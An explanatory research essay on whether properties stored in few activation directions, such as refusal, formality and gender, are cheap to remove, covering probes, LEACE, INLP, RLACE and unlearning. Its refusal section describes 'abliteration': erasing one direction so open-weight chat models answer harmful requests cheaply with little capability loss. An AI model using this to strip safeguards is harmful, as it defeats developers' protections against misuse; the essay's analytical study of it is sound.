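# Does compact representation make a trained property cheap to remove?

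## What does it mean for a trained property to be compact, and for its removal to be cheap?

People often infer that if training stores a property of a language model in only a few directions of the model's internal activity, someone can remove that property with little effort. This inference became popular after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that refusal of harmful requests depended on one direction in each of 13 chat models.

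A trained property here is anything lasting that training puts into a network, such as a habit of refusing requests, a memorised passage or a style of writing. Whether compact properties are easy to remove matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and edit them. If compactness does make removal easy, it would be harder for a developer to keep a safeguard in place but easier to remove somebody's home address.

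Suppose a firm has trained a chat model to answer in formal English, so that it writes "I need to go" where it used to write "I gotta go". Someone now wants to remove this property.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer reads the stream through a linear map, so each number it takes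 in is a weighted sum of the stream's entries. Because layers write to the stream by addition, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

A direction is a vector v of length one in this space. An activation h has a component along v, which is the single number v·h. Projection, also known as ablation of the direction, subtracts that component:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Projection leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. A projection can also subtract everything that lies in a subspace spanned by several directions. The edit rank is the number of independent dimensions that the edit removes.

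The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a direction would correspond to a concept like formality. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. If the hypothesis is right, the formal and informal versions of a sentence should differ by roughly the same vector whatever the sentence is about. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites the classic example from word vectors, in which the step from "women" to "men" roughly equals the step from "queen" to "king".

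This also suggests how to find a direction. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) run a model on pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and average the differences. Their main experiments use 100 pairs per concept.

A property has a compact representation when the subspace that carries it has few dimensions compared with the whole activation space. *Talking Heads* found that earlier transformer layers pass features to later ones through small subspaces, including a three-dimensional one in the language model GPT-2. Researchers disagree about the number of dimensions even for refusal, where *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several distinct directions.

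A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The most common kind takes a weighted sum of the activation entries and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can separate formal from informal contexts, then information about formality can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it generates text.

### Three things called removal

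Someone who reports having removed the formal English might mean that the model has stopped writing formally, that no probe can detect formality in its activations any more, or that the change will last through long conversations and any later training. In practice, removal can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, and this happens in more than one combination.

Small artificial networks can stop producing a behaviour while keeping the information behind it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built networks that compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features from them. They trained the output for one feature, B, towards zero while keeping the other outputs working. Across 100 such networks, the B output then separated inputs with B from inputs without it at an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.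 Restoring one number, the bias on that output, raised the AUROC to 0.815. This result is partly built in, because they had frozen the part of the network that forms the representation. When they trained that part at full speed too, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe detected B at close to chance. Suppression can therefore either hide a feature or weaken it, and the suppressed output alone doesn't show which has happened.

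Language models show a similar split. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small transformer to recall one sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods (training procedures meant to make a model forget). A probe for the sentence still had an accuracy of 1.000 after each method.

In the converse experiment, they used Pythia-70M, a small public language model, and fitted a probe that recognises memorised passages outside its training data. They then projected the probe's direction out of the residual stream at one layer. This removed most of the probe's advantage over a control comparison at that layer, which fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised text, and its log-probability on that text dropped by at most 0.116 nats per token. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning in levels, from suppressed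 behaviour through weakened representations to full removal. These levels are useful for grading defences, but the Pythia result suggests that progress in one respect doesn't necessarily bring progress in the others.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which addresses law and policy, calls removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs "fundamentally different goals". It adds that even retraining a model without the offending data doesn't guarantee what the model will produce, because models generalise. Removal and suppression are also confused in work on image classifiers. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for these models and could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information after most of them.

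Whether a label is unreadable depends on which readers are trying to recover it. *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, presents a method for concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a stated class of readers can no longer recover a label. The paper calls its condition for success guardedness: activations guard a label against a class of readers when no reader in the class predicts the label better than a constant guess would. It proves that activations guard a label against linear readers exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. Formal and informal contexts would therefore need the same mean activation. They could still differ in some other way that a nonlinear reader might detect.

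Evidence from unlearning suggests that removal often doesn't last. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models which had stopped producing the target keywords produced them again after fine-tuning on harmless text, and that text with similar syntax had a stronger effect than text on the same topic. Ordinary use can also bring back what was removed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that earlier turns of a dialogue reactivated suppressed knowledge, and that stronger unlearning reduced this mainly by making the model rigid. Some removals are more durable than others, though. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the unlearned model did.

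### Four parts of the cost

"Cheap" is as ambiguous as "removed". Removal cost has four parts, and we can't infer anything about the other three from a low figure for one.

Search is the work of finding out what to change. It requires labelled examples, computation and knowledge of what to look for, though the last of these is easily forgotten.

The size of an edit can be measured by its rank or by its distance. Edit rank counts dimensions, while distance measures how far the edit moves the activations. For a projection along v, the mean squared distance is the average of (v·h)², so a rank-one edit can move the activations a little or a lot, depending on how large their components along v usually are. The plain projection described above does not always move them the least. Belrose and colleagues show that the edit which defeats all linear readers with the smallest mean squared distance is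 generally an oblique (slanted) projection, because guardedness determines which directions the edit must remove but not where the activations land.

Damage is the loss to other abilities, and it has to be measured. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell modestly, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

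Durability is the work needed to make the removal last. An edit that takes a minute but must be redone after every round of fine-tuning may take more work over a year than a slower edit that lasts.

### The inference as an argument

With these distinctions in hand, the inference needs five premises:

1. A small subspace carries the property.
2. Someone can find that subspace cheaply.
3. Nothing outside the subspace carries the property.
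4. Other abilities do not need the subspace.
5. The network does not rebuild the property after the edit.

Therefore, someone can remove the property cheaply.

Premise 1 establishes only that if a subspace of k dimensions carries the property, some edit of rank k deletes whatever that subspace carries. Premise 2 limits the effort needed to find that edit, premise 3 determines whether it removes the property at all, premise 4 keeps the damage low, and premise 5 makes the result last. Once premise 4 holds, the distance moved stops mattering, since even a large displacement does no harm along a direction that nothing else uses. The inference probably feels shorter than it is because "this direction carries formality" is easy to read as "only this direction carries formality, and it carries nothing else".

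Two studies are relevant to premise 1 for formal English. Zeng and colleagues built a direction from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go" and added it to the activations of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. The model's e-mails became more colloquial as they increased the strength. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight chat model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They averaged ten features that respond to slang into one vector. This vector lowered formality in all nine languages they tried, with correlations between strength and formality from −0.33 to −0.51. An automated judge scored the formality, and it agreed only moderately with human raters (r = 0.62).

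However, both experiments add a vector, while removal subtracts one. Adding a vector may be enough to change a text's register even if the model normally sets register in some other way.

Premise 2 is most plausible here, because anyone can write pairs of formal and casual sentences. If the firm had instead trained its model to turn formal only in letters to one particular client, the subspace might be just as small, but a searcher who didn't know about the client would collect the wrong pairs and find some other direction, or none. The number of dimensions a property occupies therefore doesn't determine how easily an outsider can produce contrasting examples of it.

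Premise 3 is where readers most often confuse spread over neurons with spread over dimensions. A direction may have a nonzero entry for every one of several thousand neurons and still be one dimension. The toy projection above changed both entries of h while removing only one dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so in theory the individual entries have no special standing. (In practice some do, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) acknowledge in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*; they tentatively attribute this to a quirk of the training algorithm.) A property can therefore be spread over many neurons and still take little effort to remove.

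A property is harder to remove when it has several separate carriers. If two directions at right angles each carry formality, projecting out one leaves the other intact. Kialy and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They listed the 100 features most tied to slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At the deeper of the two layers they studied, ten features appeared on all three lists, 30 on exactly two and 210 on only one. They conclude that there is no single "slang neuron" and that most of the signal is specific to a language. Those counts depend on the cut-off at 100, and the 210 features need not be 210 independent carriers. Still, finding the features shared by all three languages would not show that English formality has no other carriers.

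The formality direction in UniAR bears on premise 4. When Zeng and colleagues added it to image tokens, people's clothes in the pictures became more or less formal, and the design moved towards or away from luxurious minimalism, though the sentence pairs didn't mention clothes. Deleting the direction to make the model's prose less formal might therefore also change its pictures, but their experiments added the vector rather than deleting it, so they don't settle this.

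Samanta and colleagues measured this kind of harm in networks where features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. Removing B's direction raised the error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Turning down the output for B did not change the error on A, but this only hides B. If the cosine between two directions is ρ, projecting out one leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. An oblique projection can leave the other direction intact, but it amplifies some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. When the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

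Premise 5 can fail while the model is producing a single answer. Suppose the edit removes formality from the activations at one layer, and the user's message opens with "Dear Sir or Madam". Those words are still in the context. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from one token's residual stream and writing into another's, so later layers may be able to work out from the greeting that a formal reply is appropriate. Projecting at every layer blocks the old direction, but the network could still use another. The property can also come back through training. If a firm fine-tunes the edited model on its business correspondence to teach it about invoices, the model may start writing formal English again.

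## When is a property that occupies one direction cheap to remove?

The case for cheap removal is strongest when a property simply shifts the average activation. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers per token, and activations average (2, 1) in formal contexts and (−2, −1) in informal ones. The line joining these averages has the direction v = (2, 1)/√5. Now take one activation from a formal context, h = (3, 1). Its component along v is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/√5 = 7/√5, so projection gives

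h′ = (3, 1) − (7/5)(2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4)

The same projection moves both class averages to (0, 0). Any weighted sum of the two numbers then averages zero in both formal and informal contexts, so a linear probe can't use a difference in averages to tell them apart. The editor needs only a set of labelled examples from which to compute the two class averages.

### Why one dimension is enough for a two-valued label

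Belrose and colleagues prove that this works in any number of dimensions. Their condition for defeating every linear reader was that all classes have the same average activation. This is equivalent to Cov(h, y) = 0, where h is the activation and y is the label, with one zero-or-one entry per class. Zero covariance means that no entry of h tends to rise or fall with any entry of y.

One half of the proof is short. A linear reader's average output over a class equals its output on the class average. With a convex loss, such as those usually used to train classifiers, varying the outputs around their average can't lower the expected loss. So if every class has the same average, no linear reader does better than the best constant answer. The other half shows that when the averages differ, some linear reader does better than any constant answer.

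A linear edit that replaces h with Ph + b therefore succeeds exactly when the matrix P sends every column of Cov(h, y) to zero. Each class has one column, which is the class's average h minus the overall average, multiplied by the class's frequency. These columns add up to zero, so with k classes at most k − 1 of them are independent. An edit of rank k − 1 is always enough, and a two-valued label needs only a rank-one edit.

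Many edits meet the condition. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least:

h′ = h − W⁺ΠW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes it. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W·Cov(h, y). Computing the formula takes only averages and covariances, without training.

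A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows why whitening helps. Let the first entry of h and the label y each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the second entry of h be their sum. Only the second entry depends on the label, so an orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which moves the activation by a mean squared distance of 2. But because the first entry partly predicts the second, replacing the second with a copy of the first hides the label just as well and reduces that distance to 1.

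To erase 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, as the theorem predicts. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction, removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable.

The guarantee covers only the data that the editor used to compute the averages. A popular check is to train a new probe on those same edited activations and see whether it performs at chance. This check is nearly worthless because the result holds by construction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. A probe on fresh data is more informative, although it still tests only whether that kind of probe can recover the property.

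### Does a successful one-direction edit show that the mechanism is one-dimensional?

The rank k − 1 depends on the number of values the label has, not on the number of dimensions the model uses. Suppose formality raises eight entries of the activation by one unit each, and eight later components each read a different entry. The class averages still differ by a single vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Projecting out its direction makes the averages equal in all eight entries, so a rank-one edit hides formality from eight separate linear readers.

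In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that successful erasure "cannot distinguish a 1D mechanism from an 8D one". They trained probes on language models' activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, many of them popular misconceptions. Erasing one direction lowered the probes' AUROC from 0.80–0.97 to 0.48–0.51 across five models. The direction also affects the model's answers in Qwen2-7B. As the strength of the direction added to its activations went from strongly negative to strongly positive, its error rate fell from 0.61 to 0.52, while adding a random direction had almost no effect.

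Estimating the number of dimensions required a different experiment. It took the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer and swapped the parts lying in a subspace, which had been trained so that the swap would flip the predicted correctness. The subspace ranged from 1 to 32 dimensions. The best size was one dimension for GPT-2-Large, three for Llama-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and five for the smallest GPT-2. These figures come from one layer in each of the five models, and the best-fitting size may not be exactly the number of dimensions the model uses. A separate estimate, based on how well probes performed in subspaces of different sizes, gave two to eight dimensions across 11 models.

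A successful one-direction edit is therefore good evidence that the property was easy to remove in that instance, but weak evidence for premise 1, that the property has a compact representation. Even in the linear case, a property that can be removed by editing one direction was not necessarily stored in one direction, so the inference from compact representation to easy removal can't be reversed.

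The edit can also hide a property in the pooled data while leaving it detectable in parts of the data. Suppose formality shifts the first entry by one unit in English text and the second entry by one unit in Russian text, and half the examples are in each language. Formal contexts then average (0.5, 0.5) and informal ones (0, 0). Projecting out the difference turns the English shift (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and the Russian shift (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). These cancel in the pooled average, so a probe for both languages together fails, while a probe trained on English alone still works.

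### Refusal as the leading case

Erasing a direction can change a model's behaviour as well as what readers can recover from its activations. The best-known evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models initially refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After Arditi and colleagues erased one direction in each model, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

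The LEACE theorem doesn't predict this result. A model could lose every linear trace of a request's harmfulness at one point in the network and still refuse, because it detects harm nonlinearly or along some other direction. The ease of removing refusal is a discovery about how these models work, or at least about how their developers trained them.

The effect was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On another set of 159 harmful behaviours, a classifier counted 78% to 84% of the edited Qwen models' answers as compliant when the developers' default instructions were included. For the edited Llama-2 models, it counted only 4% to 23% with the default instructions and 61% to 80% without them. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain the difference between the families. Removing the single direction therefore eliminated much of Llama-2's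 refusal, but some remained.

General ability barely changed. The largest model in each family gained or lost at most 1.5 percentage points on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. Of all the models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any scores on these tests outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's. The exception was TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions that Cho and colleagues also used, on which the largest models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss. They estimate that the computation for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5.

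"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" notes that its finding may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. It describes the work as an existence proof, since its method for finding the direction relied on rules of thumb, and it describes each of its measures of coherence as flawed in some way. It also leaves open what the direction means, suggesting that it may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

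Later work on newer models also found only small changes in benchmark accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, and removing a random direction changed it by at most 0.6. The largest drop, in Qwen3-32B, might be real, but it could also be noise, since a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

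However, benchmarks of this kind can miss other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed, an edit commonly called "abliteration". The models did a decision task that gave them nothing to refuse, and the originals never refused in 10,800 decisions. In both model families, the edited versions differed from the originals in how optimistic they were, wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. If the edit only made the models speak more openly, confidence should have shifted the same way in both. Only the change in optimism was a preregistered prediction, so the other findings need replication. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that benchmark scores would reveal every change the edit makes.

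### Damage to other abilities

The worked example shows how such damage can arise. The activation (3, 1) is the formal average (2, 1) plus (1, 0), and the extra unit in the first coordinate might encode something else, such as sentence length. Projection turns (1, 0) into (0.2, −0.4). A task that reads the first coordinate now receives 0.2 instead of 1, so it keeps 20% of its signal. This is the fraction 1 − ρ² from the previous section, with ρ = 2/√5. Retraining the component to read both coordinates would recover somewhat more.

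An oblique projection can avoid this loss. It subtracts twice the second coordinate from the first, then sets the second to zero. The formal average (2, 1) still goes to (0, 0), but (3, 1) now goes to (1, 0), which preserves the sentence length. However, anything else in the second coordinate ends up in the first, doubled and with its sign reversed. Belrose and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they applied LEACE to every layer of some language models. At certain layers the activations grew until the computation broke down, and they had to blend in an orthogonal projection to stop the growth.

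Two random directions usually overlap much less in a real model's high-dimensional space than in two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, ρ² averages 1/4,096, so projecting out one direction removes, on average, about 0.02% of the other's squared length. If other abilities had nothing to do with the property, removing it would usually do them negligible damage.

Some compact, easily located properties, though, are so entangled with the rest of the model that removing them badly damages it. Belrose and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, which takes 17 dimensions per layer out of the hundreds or thousands available. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse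 than the 2.66 that a predictor based only on token frequencies would score. The damage also depends on the removal method. An orthogonal projection of the same rank raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, nearly twice the figure for LEACE.

When two features overlap very closely, even the least disruptive edit for removing one damages the other. In the small networks of Samanta and colleagues, where features A and B lie on one line, removing B with LEACE raised the error on A to 0.0440, almost as much as plain projection did.

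### Damage through correlated features

Damage can also occur when the property and the other ability use perpendicular directions, because the two may be correlated in the labelled examples. Suppose a model reads biographies, and its activation shifts by (1, 0) if the person is a nurse and by (0, 1) if the person is a woman. In the examples, the share of nurses is 50 percentage points higher among women than among men. The average activation for women then differs from the average for men by (0.5, 1), which is the gender shift plus half the profession shift.

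Projecting out that difference turns the profession shift into (0.8, −0.4) and the gender shift into (−0.4, 0.2). The edit therefore damages the profession signal without deleting gender. Over the whole dataset, the two leftover shifts cancel, so women and men have the same average. But among nurses alone, a linear probe can still tell women from men.

He and colleagues prove that no other edit avoids this. Suppose women and men have equal averages within each profession. The gap between their overall averages is then β times the gap between the professions, where β is the difference between women and men in the share who are nurses (0.5 here). If β isn't zero, the overall averages can be equal only if the professions also have equal averages, which destroys the linear signal for profession. An edit that keeps that signal can hide gender in the population as a whole or within each profession,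 but not both.

They tested this on chest X-rays, using activations meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Patients with that diagnosis often have a chest tube, the attribute they wanted to hide. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own variant equalises the averages within each diagnosis and recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. Someone could still guess the tube from the diagnosis, which an edit that preserves the diagnosis could hardly prevent.

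*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead keeps the requirement of equal overall averages and also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. This protects the task in a linear sense, but by the theorem of He and colleagues, the attribute must then remain readable within some of the task's classes whenever the attribute and the task label are associated.

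This problem also arises when the editor finds the direction by training a probe. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can use the main task's features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. It does so if the task's features also predict the concept for the examples nearest the decision boundary. Standard training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and using the task's features widens that margin. The probe's direction therefore tilts towards the task's features, and projecting it out mixes them with the concept's.

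The experiments started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a perfect removal would have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". The older iterative method reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation tested except zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, some classifiers depended on the concept more after a few rounds of removal than they had before. The iterative method deletes far more dimensions than LEACE, so these results don't show how much damage a rank-one edit would do. However, the tilt also occurs with a rank-one edit, as the example of the nurses shows.

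### The least that perfect erasure must cost

All these edits aim only at linear readers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit for edits that hide the label from every possible reader:

I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | y)

The left side is the mutual information between the edited and original activations, which measures how many bits about the original survive the edit. The right side is the uncertainty about the original activation that remains once the label is known. If there are four equally likely activations, two for each value of the label, identifying one takes two bits, or one bit once the label is known. An edit can reach this one-bit limit by merging the activations in pairs, one from each class, so that the edited activation shows which pair the original belonged to but not its label.

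The paper assumes that the set of possible activations is finite and that no activation occurs under two labels. The limit then equals the total information in h minus the information in the label, so hiding a balanced two-valued label can lose as little as one bit, which is tiny for an activation with thousands of entries. The paper's construction reaches this limit only when the classes have matching distributions. Otherwise, perfect erasure loses more information.

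Removing one bit can still badly damage a particular task. By the same reasoning, the edited activation can retain at most H(t | y) bits about another task t. If t and y are both balanced and agree in 90% of cases, that limit is 0.47 bits out of 1. If they always agree, it is zero. So the bound allows erasure to do little damage in general, but no method can erase the property without damaging abilities closely tied to it.

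### Conditions for the inference to hold

When a label has two values and the readers are linear, how easy the property is to remove doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in its mechanism. The editor needs labelled examples that cover the kinds of input on which the removal has to work, including subgroups such as separate languages. Other abilities must make little use of the direction between the averages for the two label values, and the label must have little association with what those abilities predict. The edit changes behaviour only if the model relies on the deleted information and doesn't recover the property by another route.

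Refusal comes close to meeting these conditions in many open-weight models. Harmful requests are easy to tell from harmless ones, and school mathematics rarely involves anything harmful. When refusal was removed, scores fell consistently only on the benchmark whose questions are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. Part of speech is just as easy to label, but predicting any text depends on it.

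Formal English probably lies somewhere between the two. If the formal examples came from legal letters and the informal ones from football chat, removing the direction that separates them would also remove some of the model's representation of legal subject matter. Pairs that differ only in register remove the association between formality and legal subject matter from the examples, but they don't help if the model uses the same direction for both.

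## Can the number of dimensions a property occupies be measured?

One way to count a property's dimensions is to keep removing directions until no probe can detect it. The count depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses each direction. For gender in BERT's activations, two methods applied to the same biographies gave counts of one and about a hundred.

### Counting by repeated removal

The higher count comes from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced as a way to erase a label. It has four steps:

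1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the number of rounds looks like a number of dimensions. A linear probe on GloVe word vectors at first separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten directions learned by INLP lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

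For the biographies in BERT, they ran 300 rounds, partly because they had a stricter aim. They anticipated the problem with the nurses in the previous section, so they trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Hiding gender within each of 28 professions can take up to 28 dimensions even with the best possible edit, which still leaves most of the 300 rounds unexplained.

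This happens because the best direction for reading a property from the activations may differ from the direction in which the property moves them. Suppose a layer computes two numbers per token, S + N and N, where S measures formality and N measures sentence length. S is positive in formal contexts and negative in informal ones. N is unrelated to S, and both follow the same bell curve around zero.

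The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly S, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. But formality moves the activation along (1, 0), because S appears only in the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves the component along (1, 1)/√2, which is (S + 2N)/√2. This still contains S, so a second probe can guess the label correctly about 65% of the time. INLP therefore removes that direction too, which deletes the rest of the two-dimensional space, including the sentence length.

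Deleting the first number would have been enough, since only N would remain. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes an edit called mean projection, which does this by projecting out the difference between the two class averages, as in the first worked example of the previous section. In the present example that difference lies along (1, 0), so one projection hides formality and keeps sentence length.

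A weakness of mean projection is that a few outlying activations can pull a class's average away from the bulk of the class. The class averages will still be equal after the edit, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But a linear probe could still have high accuracy by classifying the bulk correctly and getting only the outliers wrong.

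### Training a probe and a projection against each other

The count of one for BERT comes from RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022). RLACE alternates between adjusting a linear probe to lower its error and adjusting a projection, which may delete only a fixed number of dimensions, to raise that error. The method is "relaxed" because it searches a larger, smoother set of matrices that contains the exact projections, which are awkward to search directly.

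They also prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the probe is a linear regression. The best regression weights depend on how the entries of the activation vary together, but the direction that must be removed is the covariance between the activation and the label. In the formality example, the weights are (1, −1) and the covariance is (1, 0).

On GloVe, removing one dimension with RLACE lowered a gender probe's accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. On BERT, removing one RLACE direction lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% expected from always guessing the more common gender. Removing one INLP direction lowered it only to 99.0%. Removing about 100 INLP directions lowered it to 53.2%, but also lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.1% to 71.9%. That classifier still scored 78.9%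 after removing the single RLACE direction.

An INLP count is therefore an upper bound on the edit rank needed to defeat linear probes, and the bound can be very loose. Taking the count at face value means overestimating both the size of the edit and the damage it does. Neither count applies to nonlinear probes, which still recovered gender from the RLACE-edited word vectors with over 90% accuracy.

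### Gender in GPT-2

The method used to find a direction affects the model's behaviour as well as probe accuracy. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained a probe on GPT-2's activations to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, then projected out the probe's direction. A new probe's accuracy fell only from about 95% to 90%, and the model's text hardly changed. The researcher had to remove more than five such directions to affect how the model used gender. Removing a single direction found by RLACE lowered probe accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The researcher found the same pattern with left-wing and right-wing politics.

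The two gender directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6. If gender moves the activations mainly along the RLACE direction, projecting out the probe's direction leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the squared length of that movement, so it's not surprising that so little changed.

The probe had found the direction with the cleanest separation between the two groups, and RLACE had found the one with the largest difference. The researcher first interpreted the results the other way around because the titles of two plots were swapped. Correcting the titles left the measurements unchanged and cleared up most of what had been puzzling. In the formality example, likewise, the probe's direction shows S without any noise, while formality causes a larger shift along (1, 0), which sentence length blurs. The researcher later found a satisfying explanation in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the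 Bush*.

The first author on the INLP and RLACE papers replied that the observation had also surprised the team. They began work on RLACE by trying to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. The author also pointed out that INLP needs many dimensions even on its own training data, so the high count isn't just a failure to generalise to new examples.

The evidence on behaviour comes from a handful of generated texts, so the experiment is suggestive at best. In another model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing the RLACE direction affected abilities on every topic. If removing a direction changes behaviour a great deal, the direction may carry much more than the property in question.

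### Changing the coordinates changes the count

The formality example is a special case of a theorem. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, start from an activation (S, N), where the label is the sign of S, and shear it into (S + *a*N, N). The shear loses no information, because subtracting *a* times the second number from the first undoes it. They prove that repeated erasure takes one round when *a* is zero and two rounds otherwise. The probe's direction is (1, −*a*), which matches the direction of the class difference, (1, 0), only when *a* is zero. Penalising large probe weights, a common precaution, tilts the probe's direction but doesn't restore the match.

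They distinguish five quantities that people call the dimension of a concept. Only the erasure count changes under the shear:

| Quantity | What it counts | (S, N) | (S + aN, N), a ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Weighted sums of the activation that together keep all its information about the label | 1 | 1 |
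| Cross-covariance rank | Independent directions in the covariance between activation and label | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | The smallest edit rank that achieves a stated kind of guardedness | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure count | Rounds of removal before a new probe fails | 1 | 2 |

Cho and colleagues swapped parts of activations to try to estimate how many dimensions the model itself uses to produce an answer. None of the numbers above measures this.

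The gap can be wider in larger spaces. In an eight-dimensional example whose guarding rank was two, the erasure count was also two in the original coordinates. Stretching some directions at least three times as much as others raised the count to eight in every trial, which means the procedure deleted the entire space.

These results assume unlimited data and exact probes. To test whether the problem arises in practice, Jin and colleagues copied a procedure from a study of video models. That study counted successful probes to estimate how many dimensions physical variables occupy. The label they tested was an angle, which the probe predicts as a sine and a cosine. The activation had four dimensions and the label needed two of them, so one round that removed two directions should have been enough.

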